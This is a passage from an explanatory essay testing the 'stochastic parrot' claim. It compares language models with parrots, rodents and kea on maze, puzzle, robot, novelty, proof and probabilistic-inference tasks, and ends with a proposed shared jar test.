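### How far the rodent comparison holds

Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves rather than testing rodents on the same tasks, and converted measures such as the length of a swim into a pass or a fail. The animals had been through several training sessions, while the models had a single run. The choice of data also affects the result. The shuttle-box figure of 70 per cent comes from rats that had exercised, and sedentary rats in the same study scored about 53 per cent.

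The models' scores are too high for a different reason. Each model took every task with three kinds of text display, and only the best of the three results counted towards its average. The leading models had ten trials per display, so a model with a true success rate of 70 per cent on every display would get a best score of about 82 per cent on average. Using only the standard view from above lowers the models' averages by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, a range that includes the rodent figure.

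In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and then has to remember its location. In CheeseBench the platform is visible on the map, and a simple route-finding program that reads the map reaches it every time. The maps also mark goals with the letter G, which people often use for "goal" in text mazes, so a model may be able to pick out the goal before it has received any reward.

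Settings unrelated to the maze can also change the score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57 per cent when it saw only its last exchange, and 20 per cent when it had to send up to 16 actions at a time. The second score is well below the 38 per cent for random actions. Some of the spread is noise, because the default settings scored 31.1, 45.9 and 46.7 per cent in three of these comparisons. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

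The strongest models did surprisingly badly on the shuttle box, where most of the proprietary models avoided the shock in only 10 to 40 per cent of trials. A basic learning program, which keeps a table of which actions worked in each situation, scored 100 per cent on the shuttle box and zero on the mazes. Associative learning is enough for the shuttle box, so these language models were weakest on a task that needs no understanding. Bugaud suggests that they were too cautious about acting early on.

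### Games without words

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, exclude language more strictly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few keys to press. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, but people can solve every game. The designers also had a program play at random for a million steps, to make sure luck would not get a player past the introductory level.

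The scores compare a model's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026) describes a quadratic penalty for extra actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people do earns only about a quarter of the credit. A model can therefore complete some levels and still get a low score.

Leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

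The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other adds two settings, one that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and one that condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes their effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

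The set-up with more memory is fairer for comparison with animals, because experimenters don't erase a rat's thoughts between turns. But an interface can also supply a method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This is closer to teaching a rat how to explore than to letting it keep its memory. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent on the public games with this method, though the researchers also replayed low-scoring games with Claude Fable 5 and kept the better score.

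GPT-6 Astra's result contradicts the strong form of *recombination*, which predicts failure on problems unlike any in the training data. However, OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 suspect that models were trained on puzzles like their earlier ones, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code when it wasn't in the prompt. Training on similar games could teach a model how to explore, but it would still have to work out the rules of each new game by playing.

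The result also contradicts *no model*, because a player can't finish in fewer actions than most people without predicting what its actions will do. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of a game in its own compact notation and used it to track the situation and plan ahead.

### Controlling a robot

Steering is a bigger problem with a robot than with a sphere. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control simulated and real robots. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and no model could get a humanoid robot off the floor. They did much better when a ready-made controller moved the legs and they chose only the speed and direction.

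Even then, the models often lost track of where the robot was. Giving them the robot's heading in degrees helped every model tested, while most visual aids did little. One task was a little like a maze without instructions, because invisible walls blocked the way to a visible goal and the model had to find another route. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent on this task, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 3 per cent.

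By November 2026 the best models were much more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code they had written, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

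General-purpose language models now compete with specialised systems at such work. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them first and second on an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

The humanoid tasks stated the goal in words, such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf, so they did not test whether a model could discover a task for itself. They are better evidence about *no reference*, because to succeed the model had to connect "box" with one object in the camera's view and then move that object. The room, lighting and layout changed each time, so repeating memorised movements would not have worked. Mistakes also had consequences, as they did for Alex when he asked for the wrong thing. Astra's successes contradict *no reference* for the objects it handled. Every model walked to its goal every time,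 but this is weaker evidence if a ready-made controller moved the legs.

The box was simulated, but Berman and colleagues also tried a real four-legged robot, which had to search an office for a table marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. It could hardly have made that mistake if "table" and "blue X" had no connection to the camera's images.

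## Whether the output is new: copied text, invented words and new proofs

A model that steers a robot to the right table has connected the word "table" to something, yet everything it writes could still be rearranged training text. *Recombination* is a claim about where the output comes from, so it needs tests of its own. Output can be new to different degrees:

| What the model produces | Example | Does the claim allow it? |
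|---|---|---|
| A copied passage | The opening of a software licence | Yes |
| Old words in a new order | A sentence about a parrot that nobody has written | Yes |
| A new structure | An argument that follows no published pattern | Only by accident |
| A new result | A correct proof of something nobody had proved | Only by accident |

New sentences alone are not evidence against the stochastic parrot claim. Bender answers people who cite them by saying that "stochastic" already implies a remix. She is right, since even an n-gram model constantly writes sentences that nobody has written before. New results are harder to reconcile with the claim. The 2021 paper describes language models as stitching text together haphazardly, and a haphazard process might produce a new proof very rarely but could not do so regularly.

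### Measuring copied text

To find out how much a model copies, researchers split its output into overlapping sequences of n tokens, called n-grams, and look each one up in the training data. The novelty of the output at length n is

novelty(n) = (n-grams in the output that never occur in the training data) / (all n-grams in the output).

Suppose the training data consists of two sentences, "the parrot ate the nut" and "the crow hid the nut under the cup", and the model writes "the parrot hid the nut". Counting each word as one token gives:

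| n | Sequences in the output | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the / parrot / hid / the / nut | none | 0% |
| 2 | the parrot / parrot hid / hid the / the nut | parrot hid | 25% |
| 3 | the parrot hid / parrot hid the / hid the nut | the parrot hid / parrot hid the | 67% |
| 4 | the parrot hid the / parrot hid the nut | both | 100% |

Any sequence that contains a new sequence is itself new, so the proportion of new sequences rises with their length, n, whoever the writer is. A figure such as 67 per cent therefore means little without the figure for human writing at the same length.

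*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) made this comparison for Pythia, a family of eight open models from 2023. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public and contains 334 billion tokens. To search it, the researchers adapted an index previously used for genomes, whose search time doesn't increase as the data grows. Each model wrote 500 texts of 1,000 tokens.

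Suitable human texts for comparison were hard to find. The Pile has a validation set of documents held back from training, but a quarter of them shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4 per cent appeared there in full. The researchers therefore also used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cut-off date.

| Length of sequence | New in the largest Pythia model's text | New in the later human text |
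|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model copied long sequences more often than people did, but most of its sequences as long as a short sentence were new. In 2021 Tom McCoy and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in smaller models trained on 40 gigabytes of text, about 3 per cent of the size of the Pile. Only 2 to 3 per cent of those models' two-token sequences were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text, but their longer sequences were new more often than people's. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data explains the difference. Larger Pythia models did copy more. Averaged across positions in the text, the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the Pile was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for people.

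Many of the copied passages were licences and standard computer code. One 64-token passage from the start of a software licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Programmers copy such passages too, but Reddit posts and scientific papers presumably contain few of them. Some of the gap between the model and people may therefore come from the kind of text each was writing.

Novelty also depends on chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable tokens. When the researchers halved it, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93 to 71 per cent. A good part of the novelty in the standard texts therefore came from the random draw, which fits the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot". At a temperature of zero the share was 69 per cent, but that result describes a single document, because a model without a prompt writes the same text every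 time at that setting.

### New wording and new ideas

In the example above, "the parrot hid the nut" describes something that neither training sentence does, while "the parrot consumed the nut" only rewords one of them. Yet the measure ranks the paraphrase as more novel, because all of its three-word sequences are new, compared with two-thirds of those in the other sentence.

Merrill and colleagues accept that they measured only wording. They suggest that novelty of wording sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because a copied passage usually repeats the old meaning too. But familiar wording can sometimes express a new idea. Mathematicians tried for decades to settle the invariant subspace problem, and the answer turned out to be "no". Judging whether an idea is new requires some knowledge of what people had already worked out, which counting n-grams cannot provide.

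### Alex's new labels

Pepperberg reports that Alex also used sound play to devise labels that nobody had taught him. The best-known is "banerry", which he said for an apple when he already knew "banana" and "cherry". Pepperberg suggested that an apple tasted a little like a banana to him and looked like a large cherry.

A simpler explanation is that Alex, who used both words to ask for fruit, may have run them together, as a tired speaker might blend "slick" and "slippery" into "slickery". The record is an anecdote, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right. People who live with a talking bird hear many odd sounds and tend to remember the ones that suit the occasion. To rule out selective memory, someone would have had to log every new utterance with its circumstances, and a listener who could not see the apple would have had to transcribe what Alex said.

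Alex made other new words by playing with sounds, and the trainers supplied the meaning afterwards. When he happened to produce an English word, they could give him the thing it names, and he might then keep using the word for it. "Banerry" is more interesting because the trainers had been trying to teach him "apple".

Alex's use of short phrases is better evidence that he followed a pattern. According to Pepperberg, he made appropriate new combinations such as "I want cracker" and "Wanna go shoulder" without practising them, and knew to avoid "Wanna go cracker". A bird that joined phrases and labels at random would often have made combinations of that last kind. Still, Alex could have done this by recombining words under a rule that some labels follow "want" and others follow "wanna go", and the situation quite possibly required nothing more.

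Wild birds provide even less evidence of invention. Pepperberg knows of one case in which a Florida scrub jay faced a perched owl and combined its alarm calls for hawks and snakes. The jay might have been describing a new kind of threat, or the owl might have triggered both calls at once, in which case the combination required no inventiveness.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A new combination looks the same whether the speaker planned it or produced it by chance, but researchers can examine the process by which a language model produces one. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it".

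Before the model wrote the first word of the line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending, which would not be expected if it chose each word only for how well it followed the last. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Because changing the representation changed the output, this is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, as was the case with Othello-GPT's board.

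The model still produced one token at a time, but a word it had not yet written influenced the ones before it, so "haphazardly stitching" describes the process poorly. The result is much weaker evidence about originality, because carrots and rabbits often appear together in English text. People who write greeting-card verses also choose the rhyme first, and they can do so without having a new idea.

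### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is a much better test of originality, because no training text contains a correct solution. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line into itself. Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator there also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

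On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that presents an operator with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how an internal research model found the proof in November.

Copying an answer from the literature would have been a bad strategy. Per Enflo and Charles Read had published counterexamples in the 1980s, but only for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. For Hilbert spaces, the claims in circulation were that every operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of this in 2013, then withdrew it because of a gap. Two papers from 2023 made the same claim, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) points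 out that both are incompatible with Claude's theorem.

Claude did have a useful source, though. While working on the problem it read a construction from an OpenAI result of October 2026, which settled a less demanding question about hyperinvariant subspaces. These must stay within themselves under every operator that commutes with the given one, meaning that the order in which the two act makes no difference. Both constructions use blocks. OpenAI's keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. If T is the operator and P is such a projection, then TP = PT, and so for every point x

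T(Px) = P(Tx).

This means that T maps the range of P into itself, so the range is an invariant subspace, which a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem must not have. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude's construction has no such projections and instead couples copies of the same block through small perturbations.

According to the strong form of *recombination*, a model does well only where it has the answer or something close to it. OpenAI's construction was close enough to start from, but copying it would have made the proof fail. Anyone who still calls the result a remix has to count finding and replacing the borrowed part that would not work as part of remixing.

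Another result from 2026 was new but drew heavily on an existing method. In September OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), whose headline quotes the words "the method is ours", reports that OpenAI then corrected the announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba's results on the problem had been improving for years, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026).

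A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses how original some of them are. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and proves that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for sifting whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The proof is therefore close to a recombination of existing methods by the paper's own description, but nobody had been able to prove the result before.

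Another paper settles whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition, so it is harder to describe as a rearrangement of their work.

### Whether luck could explain the proofs

So many open problems have been solved recently that the most remarkable proofs are unlikely to be a few lucky finds among many failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeros of the zeta function lie,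 came off the list on 20 November after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the help of internal Claude models.

Counterexamples, which one can sometimes find by trying many candidates, made up only 21 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder put their share at about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

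OpenAI did select what it published. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9 per cent of the total, and about a third of the 372 are partial solutions. But even on a generous estimate of failed attempts, the model made far too few for luck to explain the results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens a page, 20 million tokens would fill about 2,000 drafts of a ten-page proof, or eight million drafts across 4,000 problems.

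Now suppose that a proof has 100 steps, and that haphazard stitching gets each one right half the time, which is far too kind. The chance that a draft is correct is

(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰.

Eight million drafts would make no practical difference. A model could do far better by discarding bad steps as it goes and building on the good ones. But it would then be selecting steps for being correct, a process the 2021 description does not account for.

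### Reused ideas in everyday research

Models have done less well at ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models have to gather context and use tools. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

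This fits *recombination* better than the proofs do. It also differs from work on an open problem, which comes with an exact question and a way to tell whether an answer is correct, so a model can learn from its failed attempts. Someone planning a research project has to find a question worth asking, and may not learn for months whether it was a good one.

Part of a mathematician's work is to sense that there should be a theorem of some sort and to devise concepts in which to express it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls that this was the hard part of one of his own theorems, which was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. None of the 32 problems that djbinder counted required a model to do this before it could start, because people had already posed all of them.

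The Epoch results do not show that the models are incapable of original ideas either. If a model settles for its first idea, we cannot tell whether its later ideas would be more original. In a fair comparison, judges would rate proposals by people and models for originality without knowing who wrote them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the mathematics of early 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. An existence proof does not establish how common such contributions are, and new ideas seem to have been rare on the tasks Hong set.

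### What recombination still excludes

Every proof uses old symbols and, for the most part, old methods. Euclid worked from axioms he had written down in advance. The computer-checked version of Claude's theorem rests on three standard axioms, and each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A defender of the claim can call the new proofs recombination for this reason, but the word would then apply equally to Euclid and GPT-2, and would give no reason to call only one of them a parrot.

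Bender can accept this, because she says the phrase "stochastic parrot" was never a hypothesis. People who use it to predict what models will fail at need a narrower claim. The prediction that models can only return answers found in their training text was reasonable for GPT-3, but mathematical results from 2026 have refuted it.

A more defensible version is that models reach new results only by combining methods people have already developed. The Navier–Stokes result fits this well. The proof about equations in fractions fits less well, although an expert in the field might trace its parts to earlier work. But people can nearly always trace a discovery to earlier work in hindsight, even when a human made it. To make the prediction testable, experts would have to list the known methods for a problem before a model attempts it, then judge whether the solution goes beyond them.

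Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, suggests another way to recognise a new idea. He expects that once mathematicians understand the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers, they will use them for all sorts of new things. Four other papers in the release already cite the zeta result, but a paper can cite a theorem without using the idea behind its proof. It would be stronger evidence of a new idea if mathematicians applied the new sieve to questions that the model that wrote the paper did not address.

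The version of the claim most likely to hold up is that models can answer the questions people pose but cannot come up with the definitions that make new questions possible. Solving famous problems is weak evidence against it, even when a proof introduces a new tool. A model would refute it by proposing, without being given a problem to solve, a definition that mathematicians found worth studying for its own sake.

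## How to design one test for a parrot and a language model

No published study appears to have put GPT-4 and a parrot through the same procedure. The shell game is the nearest match, but Griffin and the models played different versions of it. Rane and colleagues tried something closer to a shared test by giving GPT-4o (2024) a task that researchers often use with animals. The subject sees two items at a time and learns from feedback to choose A over B, B over C, and so on down a hidden order. It then has to choose between items it has never seen together, such as B and F.

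GPT-4o learned each pair of words from feedback within three to five trials, but it was right on only 40 per cent of the new pairs, no better than guessing. When a prompt stated a similar order in words, listing animals from largest to smallest, GPT-4o scored 97 per cent. Its score fell to 78 per cent when the stated order contradicted the animals' real sizes, so part of the higher score probably came from prior information about animals' sizes. Whether a tester credited GPT-4o with the ability would therefore have depended on which version they used.

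### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because they often failed a test in which an experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that the dogs were following the container rather than the treat, and that dogs have since done better on other tests.

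Language models' mistakes with long sums can have a similar cause. A model reads a long number in chunks of several digits, and the chunks of the two numbers it is adding may not line up. Splitting the numbers into chunks from right to left greatly improves the model's arithmetic, so the mistakes are poor evidence that it cannot add.

Sometimes a subject does a different task from the one the tester set. In the n-back test of working memory, the subject says whether each item matches the one n steps earlier. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's low scores that its working memory was limited. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that the weakest models' errors fitted a different value of n from the one in the instructions. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and then drift to another.

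The usual safeguard is a control trial that requires everything the test trial does except the ability in question. A subject that fails the control either has not understood the task or cannot see or respond well enough to do it, so its failures on the test trials are little evidence that it lacks the ability.

### People as the standard

Testers can also be unfair by comparing an animal or a machine with an idealised person. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, calls this error "anthropofabulation". For example, image classifiers confidently label some patterns that look meaningless to people. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while the people judging the patterns did not. People given a similar list could predict the classifiers' choices with high accuracy.

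Juliane Bräuer and her colleagues argue against using human intelligence as the benchmark for other species, according to *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. Comparing a parrot with a model still requires a common standard. A gamble provides one because the odds determine the better choice, whatever people would do. People should also take the test under the same restrictions as the parrot and the model, though Goto notes in *Beyond Anthropomorphism by Design* that this is not yet routine.

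### Matching the evidence and the answers

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) shows how to give people and vision-language models the same test. In each condition, 100 people did one trial each, and every model did the same 100 trials. The models chose which of two pictures would come next, so they did not have to explain anything.

A language model can fail even a two-way choice when it has the ability being tested. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes small models whose probabilities distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but which did badly when asked to judge them. Experimenters can therefore record the probability of each permitted answer as well as the answer the model gives.

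Two subjects with similar scores may also make different errors. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama model scored 78.5 per cent at comparing quantities and a Mistral model scored 74.8 per cent. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent as the ratio between the quantities grew from 1.05 to 3, as it would for an animal with an approximate number sense. The Mistral model's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between them. When comparing plain numerals, it scored exactly 50 per cent because it always chose the option in the same position.

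### Unequal subjects

A parrot study may have one bird with years of training, while an experimenter can run a model thousands of times. But repeated runs of one model don't count as separate subjects. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models and human linguistic cognition*, ran each model 40 times to match the 40 people they tested in each language. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so the runs varied much less than 40 people would. It is better to test several models on many different items, and to report each bird's results separately.

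Birds get tired or bored, so experimenters can keep their sessions short, as they did with Griffin in the shell game. Models are sensitive to wording, so experimenters can report results for several wordings or remove as much wording as possible from the test.

A trainer may cue a bird, and a model's training data may contain the test. The usual precautions include testers who do not know the hypothesis and newly written items. Experimenters can also add trials that give the subject no legitimate way to find the right answer. A score above chance on these trials would mean that information about the answers was leaking to the subject.

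### Kea and the jars

In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) taught six kea, parrots from the mountains of New Zealand, that they could exchange a black token for food but would get nothing for an orange one. An experimenter then took one token from each of two transparent jars, with a cardboard lid hiding which token it was, and held out two closed fists for the kea to choose between.

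The table gives the results for each bird's first 20 trials, after a correction described below. Ratios are black tokens to orange ones.

| Test | Better jar | Other jar | Correct choices | Kea above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total | 100:20 | 20:100 | 68% | 3 of 6 |
| Same number of black tokens | 20:4 | 20:100 | 75% | 4 of 6 |
| Same number of orange tokens | 57:63 | 3:63 | 82% | 6 of 6 |
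| Barrier, first version (tokens above it) | 20:4 | 20:20 | 85% | 6 of 6 |
| Barrier, second version (tokens above it) | 20:20 | 4:20 | 80% | 5 of 6 |
| One experimenter looks while choosing | 55:55 | 55:55 | 68% | 3 of 6 |

In the barrier tests, each jar held 40 black and 40 orange tokens, but the experimenter could reach only those above a foam disc. A bird that judged each jar by all its tokens would have had to guess.

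Before the last test, the kea watched one experimenter look into a mostly orange jar and always take a black token. Another looked away and took black tokens from a mostly black jar. When half the tokens in each jar were black, three kea preferred the experimenter who looked. This is weaker evidence than the barrier results, because that experimenter kept taking black tokens during the test, so a bird could have learned from its rewards whom to choose.

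Three months later, Bastos and Taylor (2020) acknowledged in *Addendum* that the kea might sometimes have seen a token between the experimenter's fingers. They found 10 such trials among the 432 they could check on video, and replaced or removed them along with an estimated share of the rest. They also ran a control in which both jars were half black but one fist always held a black token. The experimenters wore mirrored sunglasses, as they had in the main tests. No kea did better than chance, so the birds were probably not reading the experimenters' behaviour.

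A bird can also succeed by repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that was not. In *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?*, most of the monkeys relied partly on this rule, and only one showed clear evidence of inference. In the kea's first test, a bird following the rule would get a reward and stay 100 times in 120 after choosing the better jar, and would get nothing and switch 100 times in 120 after choosing the worse one. From the second trial on, it would therefore choose the better jar 83 per cent of the time without understanding the proportions.

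The rule cannot help on the first trial of a test. Across the six tests, the kea got 25 of 36 first trials right, and birds that guessed would do that well only 1.4 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence that they were using the jars, though a preference for blacker-looking jars could have carried over from one test to the next.

Giraffes have since chosen correctly with the first three pairs of ratios, in a test that used food instead of tokens. *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information* reports that they mastered the first task in an average of 1.2 sessions, compared with 3.9 for kea "tested with the same procedure". But the kea also had to remember which token they could exchange. The 3.9 matches their average over all three pairs, and they needed six blocks of 20 trials for the first pair. These differences make it hard to say which species learned faster.

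### Griffin's bucket

*Initial evidence for probabilistic reasoning in a grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (Clements, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that Griffin answered in words. An experimenter put three objects of one kind and one of another into an opaque bucket, for example three corks and a piece of paper, then took one out without showing it, and Griffin had to name it. According to Pepperberg, he named the more common object in 76 per cent of 96 trials and the rarer one in 24 per cent.

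Pepperberg interprets Griffin's answers as probability matching, in which a subject names each object about as often as it should turn up. Matching would give the right answer about 63 per cent of the time, while always naming the more common object would be right 75 per cent of the time. But a bird that tried to name the common object every time and erred on a quarter of the trials would produce the same figures. Testing a second ratio of objects would separate the two explanations. With nine corks and one piece of paper, a matching bird should say "cork" about 90 per cent of the time, and the error-prone bird still about 75 per cent.

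Griffin's bucket test also doesn't separate proportion from number, since the more likely object was always the one he had seen more of. He could have answered by naming the more common object, without thinking about the draw.

Many people match probabilities too. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers, only 30 to 36 per cent chose the best strategy on two problems of this kind. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had six language models answer as those people would, and every model chose the best strategy. If human behaviour were the standard, Griffin would look better than the models even though his strategy wins less often.

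Matching would also mean something different in a model. If a model assigned "cork" a probability of 75 per cent and sampled its answers at random from its probabilities, it would reproduce Griffin's figures without any strategy.

### Two pairs of jars

The kea never had to choose between a jar with better odds and a jar with more black tokens. In the first five tests, a bird could have succeeded by subtracting the number of orange tokens from the number of black ones in each jar and choosing the jar with the larger result. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) describes a test in which apes preferred a draw from 12 good items and 3 poor ones to a draw from 100 good and 400 poor, even though the first set had far fewer good items. But the apes could have been avoiding the jar with more poor items, a rule that may also explain some of the capuchin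 monkeys' choices in a similar test.

One pair of jars cannot rule out both shortcuts. Let the better jar have r rewarded and u unrewarded tokens, and the other jar R and U. If

r/u > R/U and r < R, then u < U.

Whenever the better jar has fewer rewarded tokens, it must also have fewer unrewarded ones, so a subject can choose correctly just by avoiding unrewarded tokens. The test therefore needs a second pair of jars for which that rule gives the wrong answer.

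Suppose the first pair is 18:2 against 60:40. The chances of drawing a rewarded token are

18/20 = 90% and 60/100 = 60%,

or odds of 9 to 1 against odds of 3 to 2. The jar with better odds has 42 fewer rewarded tokens. The second pair is 40:60 against 2:18, with chances of 40 and 10 per cent. Now the better jar has 42 more unrewarded tokens.

| Rule for choosing | 18:2 or 60:40 | 40:60 or 2:18 |
|---|---|---|
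| Better proportion | 18:2 | 40:60 |
| More rewarded tokens | 60:40 | 40:60 |
| Fewer unrewarded tokens | 18:2 | 2:18 |
| Larger difference, rewarded minus unrewarded | 60:40 | 2:18 |
| Smaller total | 18:2 | 2:18 |

Only the first rule gives the better choice for both pairs. The experimenter should score which fist the subject chooses and ignore what is in it, because with the first pair both fists will hold the same kind of token 58 per cent of the time, and in another 6 per cent of trials only the worse choice will earn a reward.

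For a parrot, the experimenter could mix the two pairs within a session, with 20 trials of each spread over several days. A bird that guessed would get 15 or more right on both pairs about once in 2,300 attempts. To stop the bird from basing its choices on its last reward, the experimenter could give no rewards on the test trials. Most trials could be easier ones, with jars that are entirely rewarded or entirely unrewarded, and the bird would get its usual rewards on these. The easier trials would also show whether the bird was still attentive.

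### The same jars for a model

A camera beside the perch could film the parrot's trials so that a vision-language model receives the same scenes. Bastos and Taylor's experimenters sometimes crossed their hands, but the experimenter in this test should not, because a model that lost track of a hand might fail even if it had understood the jars.

The tokens should be new shapes without familiar names, and each shape should be the rewarded one in half the runs. The model also has to learn what to do without an explanation, and with even less help than in Bugaud's rodent tests. It would see only the pictures, the two permitted replies and a score:

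1. The film shows two open hands, each holding one token. The model replies "L" or "R" and receives a 1 for the rewarded shape and a 0 for the other. This continues until it gets 17 of 20 right, the standard the kea had to meet.
2. The hands draw from a jar containing only rewarded tokens and a jar containing only unrewarded ones, again with scores. A model that cannot learn this step does not go on to the test.
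3. The model sees one test pair and replies without receiving a score. The next test pair starts from a fresh copy of the same training record, so no test trial can influence another.
4. Some trials use two jars with equal proportions. A consistent preference there would reveal a bias or a leak.

The test should include hundreds of other pairs built on the same two patterns, and the size and spacing of the tokens must vary. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) notes that people's judgements of number depend partly on the size and density of objects and the area they cover, and it controls for these cues in its test pictures. If the rewarded tokens are sometimes smaller than the others, the subject cannot succeed just by choosing the jar with the largest share of one colour.

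### Predictions to write down first

*Memorised text.* *Twin-2K-500* reprints a well-known puzzle about drawing a black marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 1 black marble among 10 (10 per cent) and the large tray has 8 among 100 (8 per cent), so the small tray is the better choice. A model that recognised the puzzle and repeated its answer would choose the smaller jar every time, which would be right for 18:2 and wrong for 40:60.

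A subject that uses a counting shortcut and picks the jar with the most rewarded tokens would fail with the first pair and pass with the second. One that picks the jar with the fewest unrewarded tokens would make the same choices as the model that repeats the puzzle's answer. To separate those two, the experimenter could add a pair of jars with equal totals, such as 15:5 against 5:15. Avoiding unrewarded tokens would still lead to the better jar, but looking for the jar with fewer tokens overall would not help.

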